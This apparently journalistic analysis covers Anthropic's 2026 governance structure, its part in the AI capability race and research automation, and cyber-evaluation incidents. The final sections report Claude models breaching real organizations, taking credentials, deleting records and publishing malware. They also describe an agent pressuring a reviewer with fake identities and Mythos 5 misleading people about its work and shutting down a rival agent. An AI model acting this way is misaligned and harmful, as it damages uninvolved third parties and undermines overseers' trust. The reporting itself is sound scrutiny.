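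The board has seven seats. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. According to KSL, Hastings is lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up a new safety and risk committee. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, an Anthropic investor, was also a director when Narasimhan joined. One seat was vacant in September 2026, according to stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*. If Razavi still serves, she and the five directors named above fill the other six.

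### What the prospectus changed

In August 2026, The Standard's *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Dario Amodei extra voting power* cited a report that the founders would receive stock with extra votes, which Anthropic's leaders had never had before. Anthropic gave the details in its prospectus of October 26, just over three weeks before the shares began trading. It told investors it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure", with five classes of common stock.

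| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | General matters, one vote per share, with at most 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
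| F | A company owned by the founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of the Class T directors | No |

The main addition is the Class F share, which belongs to Founder LLC, a company whose first members are the seven co-founders. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can direct it. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of founders agrees, the share's votes split the same way as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could presumably control 50.1% of the vote.

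The founders' share of the votes is much larger than their share of the stock. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each founder, or about 1.7 billion together. Lichtenberg reports that the 847 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund amount to about 5% of the company, which puts the founders' combined stake at roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Doing so would not reduce their Class F vote, and new stock cannot dilute it.

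Founders often have extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's structure is more unusual because it combines founder control with a trust that is supposed to choose most of the board.

The trust can elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Anthropic describes the Class T directors as a majority, and Stokel-Walker gives the trust four of the seven seats. The AP reports that the trust nominates the fourth director, but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can join or leave, and the founders will probably control the committee. The other stockholders elect the remaining three directors, which in practice gives those seats to the founders.

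They can do so partly because the trust has the power to elect most of the board, which leads Nasdaq to treat Anthropic as a "controlled company". Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. That committee can refuse the trust its fourth director.

The panel for the *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic its B for governance before the founders' extra votes became public.

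### Changing or removing the trust's rights

The listing changed who could threaten the trust. Public investors now have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so they cannot reach a supermajority of those votes without the founders. The founders cannot reach a high supermajority alone. If the old 85% threshold still applied and counted the Class F share, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Any Class A votes they hold would count toward that 70%.

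Mowshowitz reads the prospectus differently, concluding that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. This suggests that votes from the employees' Class E stock count on this question. Anthropic's cover page does not name the "limited matters" on which employees vote, but stol.it had reported in September that the company planned a class of employee stock whose vote would be decisive on certain questions.

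If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would not need the trustees or public investors to agree. But Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties must substantially agree. Both can be correct, since winning over thousands of employees could be difficult. It is unclear whether the old thresholds still apply after the listing or how many employees would have to agree, so the current threshold may not be 85%.

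Much would then depend on the staff. Many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they might defend trustees who wanted to delay a dangerous model. But employees also tend to own stock and admire the founders. At OpenAI in 2023, an employee revolt and investor pressure reversed the board's dismissal of Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff did not have.

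Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. According to KSL, if the share passed to someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. But an independent body would no longer choose the directors. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

### A disputed launch

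Suppose the trustees decide that Anthropic should not launch a new model, and Dario Amodei refuses to delay it. The trustees would first need enough information to be sure of their position. They could request it immediately, but the company could take time to answer and might withhold some of it. Their right to advance notice may not help, because it covers certain board actions, and executives may approve a launch without a board vote.

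The trustees could intervene early by refusing to approve a Risk Report, but only if the case for launching relied heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies. Management could then make a different case for the launch, and Anthropic could rewrite the policy, as it has before. The trustees could also request an outside review, but that takes time and does not by itself stop the launch.

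The trustees could complain to Amodei the same day, and he could ignore them. They would then have to turn to the directors, who could meet quickly and order a delay or replace him. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a question. The directors would probably have to insist on deciding it themselves.

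On a full board of seven, directors who wanted a delay would need four votes. The three chosen by the trust alone would have to persuade either the seventh director or one of the three chosen by the founders. If the seventh seat were empty, the board could split three to three, and management could go ahead.

The directors the trust picks might also disagree with the trustees. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors". A director such as Hastings could listen to the trustees, decide they were wrong, and vote for the launch.

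The trustees could then remove him. They could probably do so within days, since they hold the only Class T share, but finding a suitable replacement might take much longer. They could also replace the other two directors they elect directly, but would then be one vote short of a majority. To replace the seventh director, they would need the consent of a committee that the founders probably control. Gadinis warned that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

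Meanwhile, Anthropic could launch the model. The board could order the company to withdraw it later, but that would not undo any harm the model had already caused. The trustees' fastest option might be to object publicly or resign. Either would be very embarrassing for a company that sells itself on safety, and would put pressure on management, but nobody would be required to do what the trustees wanted.

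The trustees could still win if the seventh director joined them. The founders could not reverse that vote by electing new directors, because they control only three seats. They would have to persuade the seventh director to change sides or, on Mowshowitz's reading, get employees to vote with them to change the trust. Organizing that vote would probably take longer than calling a board meeting. Under the 2023 terms, the company or a group of large, long-term stockholders could also go to court and argue that the trustees had misused their powers.

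OpenAI has a clearer rule for this situation. Stokel-Walker reports that its nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted these terms in an agreement with California's attorney general. They may be weaker in practice, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman or someone he designates makes the ordinary release decisions. But the committee has explicit power to stop a launch, while Anthropic's trustees would have to work through directors who might disagree.

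### Independence from investors, founders and management

Anthropic calls the trust independent, and the evidence is strongest for its independence from investors. The trustees own no stock, and neither Amazon nor Google can vote its Class N shares on general matters. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. It also expects the structure to make an unwanted merger harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

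Gadinis illustrated the value of this with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. Anthropic's directors could refuse a similar offer because they must also consider the public. The founders' votes protect the directors from investors who might otherwise replace some of them for refusing.

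Investors can still put pressure on the company without outvoting anyone. Anthropic needs money for computing power, and its employees will notice if the share price falls. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly. She wonders whether American companies will keep their safeguards if Chinese competitors offer models that answer anything. The public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, and Kreps suspects that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely mistake what they are doing for what is good for humanity.

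The trust is much less independent of the founders, who elect three directors, probably control the committee that must approve a fourth, and may be able to change the trust's powers with the employees' help. Frazier called the appointment of five people to oversee such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

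Anthropic replies that the founders are the right people to have this power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the company described them to investors as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders plan to give away most of their stock, which makes it less likely that they want control to get richer. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. Someone who has confidence in the founders could therefore see them as Anthropic's first protection against investors, with the trust as a backup.

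This order is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation in 2023, which was that it gave the trust power gradually because checks and balances would become more important as the company's effects on the world grew. Anthropic now says it has met its threshold for automated AI research, and it has just given the founders a majority of the general votes. If the next few years are as dangerous as the company believes, the founders will have the most power during them, and the trust may not have its full influence until afterward.

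This problem remains even if the founders have good intentions. A founder who does not care about money could still be too confident in his own model or too afraid of losing to a less careful competitor. Outside trustees would be most useful when the founders were sincere but wrong, which is also when the founders would have the strongest reasons to overrule them.

Several of the founders, including both Amodeis, run the company, so the trustees' independence from management is hard to separate from their independence from the founders. The trustees also depend on management for much of what they know. Morley and colleagues say they deliberately wanted trustees to have some independence but also to work closely with the company. This closeness should help trustees understand the decisions they oversee, but it may also make them reluctant to oppose the people they work with.

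The trust's record suggests that it mainly gives advice. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes it as a group that advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. Trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit its release of Claude Mythos, a powerful model it held back from general use for several months. If so, they had some influence on an important decision. But Anthropic's leaders also wanted to limit the release, so the episode does not show what would happen if they rejected the trustees' advice. The trustees are not publicly known to have ever forced management to change course.

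In Frazier (2026), *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discuss what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. One obvious step would be for Anthropic to let the trust choose its fourth director without the founders' consent. Another would be to give the trustees or the safety committee an explicit right to delay a launch for a fixed period. Neither step would give public investors more power, so Anthropic could take both without weakening its protection against them.

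Gadinis expects some of the pressure to come from disclosure. Investors will ask a public company many more questions than a private one, and he thinks Anthropic will answer partly because the law requires it and partly to earn their trust. More disclosure would not help the trustees prevail in a dispute, but it would help outsiders notice if the trustees lost.

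## Anthropic's part in the capability race

The founders who hold most of Anthropic's votes have also chosen to compete to build the most capable AI models. Critics say that Anthropic led people to believe it would not advance the frontier and then did, that by competing it makes other companies move faster, and that it is now pursuing recursive self-improvement, which its own chief executive calls dangerous. Each of these charges needs its own evidence, because a company could speed up the race without having promised to hold back, or break such a promise with little effect on its rivals.

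### The alleged promise to stay behind

The claim that Anthropic promised not to advance the capability frontier comes mainly from private conversations with Dario Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, came away believing that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", and said so in an online post that has since disappeared. The writer Gwern Branwen then described a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, almost a year before the first Responsible Scaling Policy. As Branwen remembered it, Anthropic planned to invest heavily in scaling and to build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but it would release only its second-best models and would wait for another company to go further before catching up.

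Under that plan, Anthropic could have trained the world's most capable model as long as it didn't sell access to it. The alleged promise would therefore have restricted releases but not frontier research.

The two accounts support each other, although Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had, which may have influenced Gwern's memory. They also fit the assurances that Ruben Bloom says employees gave him in 2022.

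People who reject the charge mostly agree that Anthropic's staff talked this way. One longtime member of the AI-safety community recalled them saying that they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He thought these were always clearly ideas about strategy, not commitments, and had barely heard of a promise before 2024. Even critics who believe the story concede that Anthropic never made a firm public commitment.

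The argument became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The company announced that the models set new industry benchmarks and that the largest outperformed its peers on most common tests. Defenders answered that this model was barely better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of those tests and worse than a later version of GPT-4, so Anthropic had caught up with the frontier without "meaningfully" advancing it. This defense worked for Claude 3, but it is hard to apply to later models, several of which were the most capable in the world when they came out.

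In 2022, Amodei probably described a real intention that his listeners took as a commitment. Nobody has produced a written version, and there is no good evidence that he was lying about his plans then. The milder charge, that Anthropic failed to correct this impression once its plans changed, is much stronger. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who defended the new safety policy, thought that talk of not pushing the frontier had done more for recruitment than the policy did. If so, the company benefited from the impression it left uncorrected.

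After Claude 3, some critics asked Anthropic to say plainly whether it intended to push the frontier. Amodei comes close to answering them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), where he writes that his strategy of leading by example works better for the company in front.

### How much Anthropic speeds up the others

OpenAI has set more capability records than Anthropic. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, its Capabilities Index. By September 2026, Epoch's tables listed 26 models that had set a new record on the index. OpenAI made 19 of them, Anthropic five, and other developers two.

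This count has serious limits. It treats tiny and large improvements alike and leaves out models that companies use internally but never release. It also stops before a busy autumn, in which Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Still, the count is hard to reconcile with either the idea that Anthropic has led the race for most of its existence or a plan to release only second-best models.

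A company can also speed up a race without winning it. If Anthropic is two months behind OpenAI, OpenAI has less time to test a model before it loses customers, and Anthropic has less time if OpenAI is the one behind. Amodei accepts part of this in the November essay, where he acknowledges "a real tension" because being ahead "also accelerates the field". He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

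Amodei's evidence for the race to the top is mostly about hiring. When someone turns down other companies because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks that person to tell those companies why. He says that after a few conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it also suggests that competitors watch Anthropic closely and copy what helps it compete. They have at least as much reason to copy a technique that makes its models more capable.

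Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence encourages others to race too, while its "race to the top" encourages them to be more careful. He considers this a poor trade if Anthropic itself isn't careful enough, and he thinks it isn't. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for being in front.

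This evidence doesn't show how much later rival models would have appeared without Anthropic, and it would be very hard to find out. OpenAI and Google had their own reasons to hurry. The charge that Anthropic adds to the pressure is well supported, since Amodei concedes it, but estimates of how much it adds are mostly guesswork. Whether the company's presence still lowers the total risk is a separate question.

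### Automating its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The company said it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable, but it was already handing a growing share of its research to Claude. Fortune (2026) reported from the same post that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025.

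The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because a team can write eight times as much without learning eight times as much. Anthropic later published a more direct measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. These figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they deserve some caution.

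In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model) found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Estimates have risen slightly since then. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put the speedup at about 1.7 times, and METR's November study put it at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

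Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's number was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders who measure Anthropic's part in the race by its releases will therefore tend to notice the acceleration late.

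Infobae also reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic makes an extra 0.9 years of progress each year. If AI supplies 80% of that, or about 0.7 years, the speedup from AI alone is roughly 1.7. So Anthropic could be moving almost twice as fast as before without AI alone having doubled its pace. This explains much of the difference between METR's result and the September system card, but the 80% figure is very uncertain.

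The overall estimate is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR was more confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration.

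In the earlier *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic might be driving an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. That last finding from METR's study doesn't settle what caused the jump at Mythos, but it makes compute a much less likely explanation for the past year as a whole.

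METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A trend that rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months is an unreliable basis for predicting dates, but forecasts of slow change have also been inaccurate. Mowshowitz points out that the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

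Some academics think warnings about AI improving itself are overblown. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology complains of a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he sees no real cause for concern. They were responding to the June post, and its evidence was largely about code. METR's study is better evidence that something has changed, but it does not show that AI can run the process without people.

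Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* object to Anthropic's conduct because they take the danger seriously. In July they wrote of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and Jacob Coxon made much the same accusation when he resigned in September. Anthropic responds by distinguishing heavy use of AI under human supervision from letting a model build its successor alone. Amodei calls the second "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", in a passage of the November essay that Freedom Bunker quotes.

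The distinction is real, but each step from 26% toward 100% may look like a small extension of the last, and each makes the company faster. Anthropic would have to stop at some point, while its competitors might not, and it has not said what percentage would be too high.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus and concluded that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also found that the company did not intend to slow down on its own.

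Companies have legal reasons to tell investors about anything that could hurt the business, so a warning about losing to rivals is not surprising. Mowshowitz also thinks the document understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, because the company wants to sound like a normal company. But these points don't easily explain the plan to automate its research. If Anthropic's success depends on that automation, any limit on it will badly hurt the business, whatever its leaders believe about the danger.

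Anthropic's contracts for computing power add to the pressure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. The two totals probably cover different kinds of contract.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $800 billion is nearly 12 years of revenue. The company may well be able to pay, since it had $131 billion on hand and its revenue had grown 45% in three months. It will also use much of this computing power to serve customers. But these commitments make sense only if sales keep growing very quickly, which is harder if its models fall behind.

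### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his first call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on September 12, six weeks before the prospectus. He argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the Hugging Face platform without anyone asking them to.

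He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He also said similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show deception and cheating, so he now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he does not want a halt.

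The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give independent evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access immediately, but made the rest of the plan conditional on what others do.

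Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the promised access would give evaluators desks, badges and company computers, and let them publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not withhold findings for being unfavorable. Infobae calls this a serious measure that no other developer had taken, but points out that letting evaluators watch is not the same as slowing down. It argues that Amodei repeats Coxon's diagnosis almost point for point and differs only on the remedy.

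Amodei has a good legal reason for part of the condition. Competitors who agree to limit what they develop may violate antitrust law, so he wants the US government to let them coordinate. But antitrust law does not stop one company from slowing down alone, and Anthropic's reason for not doing so is competitive. Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

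### Responses from rivals and governments

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

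Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed it. Alberto concludes that the slowdown will not happen.

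The part involving outside evaluators has progressed furthest. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September recommends similar steps. Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but says it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies will not give outsiders full access to their intellectual property.

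METR's study of Anthropic's research speed began before the evaluator program and was separate from it. METR interviewed about 15 key staff and saw data that no outsider had seen before, but Anthropic could redact whatever it liked. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

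No agreement among companies to limit the pace of research appears to have followed by early December.

### Restraint that did not wait for rivals

Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, is Anthropic's best example of acting alone. Anthropic had it in February 2026, allowed only limited access that spring, and did not release it generally until June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

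Nobody outside the company can verify how much of a lead it lost, and releasing a powerful hacking tool could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and public anger. But a four-month delay is long in a field where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for safety without waiting for anyone else.

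Withholding a model from customers is weaker evidence about the race to build more capable models, because its developer can still use it for research, as Musk's reply implied. A company could release nothing for months and still pull ahead in a race to automate research.

The steps Amodei announced on November 30 address this gap more directly. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. It used the time to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if the results are not good enough. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models while it improves its ability to detect misuse.

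| Date (2026) | What Anthropic did or promised alone | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Held Mythos back from general release | Nothing |
| June | Nothing | A pause across the industry |
| September 12 | Embedded evaluators | Joint limits on the pace of progress, then international agreements |
| November 30 | Pretraining delay of at least six weeks; 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next; pause in general releases | A law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days, among other rules |

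Critics are therefore no longer quite right to say that Anthropic offers to slow down only if its rivals do too. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These steps took resources, and Anthropic began them without a matching promise from any competitor.

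It is unclear how much these delays slow the company. Small-scale research continued during the six-week delay, but even if all progress had stopped, a company moving at twice its old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year would still make as much progress as it used to make in almost 1.8 years. The 14-day wait could matter more, since the three internal models that METR examined finished training only a month or two apart. But older models can keep doing capability research during the wait, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

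Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when pretraining starts. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors in its October 26 prospectus, as something that might slow the company relative to competitors. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means the November essay announced something Anthropic had already decided. Two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, had come out on November 9, ten days before the shares began trading.

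Other critics object to the proposed law more than to the voluntary steps. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block the training or release of dangerous models, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told his followers that such rules would let large companies shut out smaller ones and would leave nobody to control the regulator. The proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, which partly addresses the worry about small firms, but new companies would find it harder to catch up with Anthropic.

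Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains how the company would find out, or why he is confident that it would then stop.

Anthropic itself must decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. But if the evaluators can see the evidence and publish their views on it, outsiders will have a better basis than Anthropic's word for judging the delay.

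## Test breaches and military use in 2026

Outside evaluators would have been useful to Anthropic earlier in the year. Claude models broke into the systems of at least four outside organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills, and Anthropic didn't notice until it went looking in late July. The *AI Safety Index* gave the company a C+ that month, but the grade doesn't reflect the breaches because the panel used evidence gathered up to June 3. Some of the breaches had happened by then, and one involved Claude Opus 4.7, the model the panel examined, but Anthropic didn't know about them yet.

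### The breaches

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It found the three incidents the next day, notified the affected organizations on July 27 and disclosed the incidents publicly on July 30. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

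The breaches occurred in six runs, or about one in 23,500. In four of them, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model compromised a third company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as real.

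In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch of tests with internet access that its first review had missed. The incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it. When it couldn't, it gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and viewed one person's private information.

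Anthropic disclosed this incident on September 9. By then it had extended its search far beyond its cyber tests, to roughly 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as severe. This result is more reassuring than that of the first search, though Anthropic again relied largely on automated tools, including Claude.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident with Mythos 5. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer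 refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The count of 17 actions to two somewhat exaggerates the difference between the models, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. Counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. That is still a large gap, although the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

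AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had no live monitoring designed for the test. Faulty instructions also made some tasks look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. But agents went out of bounds even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

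In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything they found was part of the exercise. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

Anthropic also gave this explanation to Congress. In a complaint that Mowshowitz reprinted, Calvin says the company wrote a letter attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" and later walked it back.

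Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of the July explanation. The company now thought its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and had acted recklessly, pursuing a narrow task even when this could do harm. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

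Anthropic's researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and added clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They also reran the research model, which kept attacking in most of the new runs. Anthropic concluded that the research model's original stop, which the company had found encouraging in July, may have been luck.

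The September assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post did not.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real behavior. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have safeguards that the test versions lacked.

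Anthropic had meanwhile become less confident in its models' alignment. In February it rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In August, before Claude Opus 5.5, its Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The reasons included tests in which Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent.

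Outsiders have had only a limited chance to check Anthropic's description of the risk as "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but redacted nothing.

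METR also agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. The Indian Express noted that this investigation is separate from METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed.

### What Anthropic paused and changed

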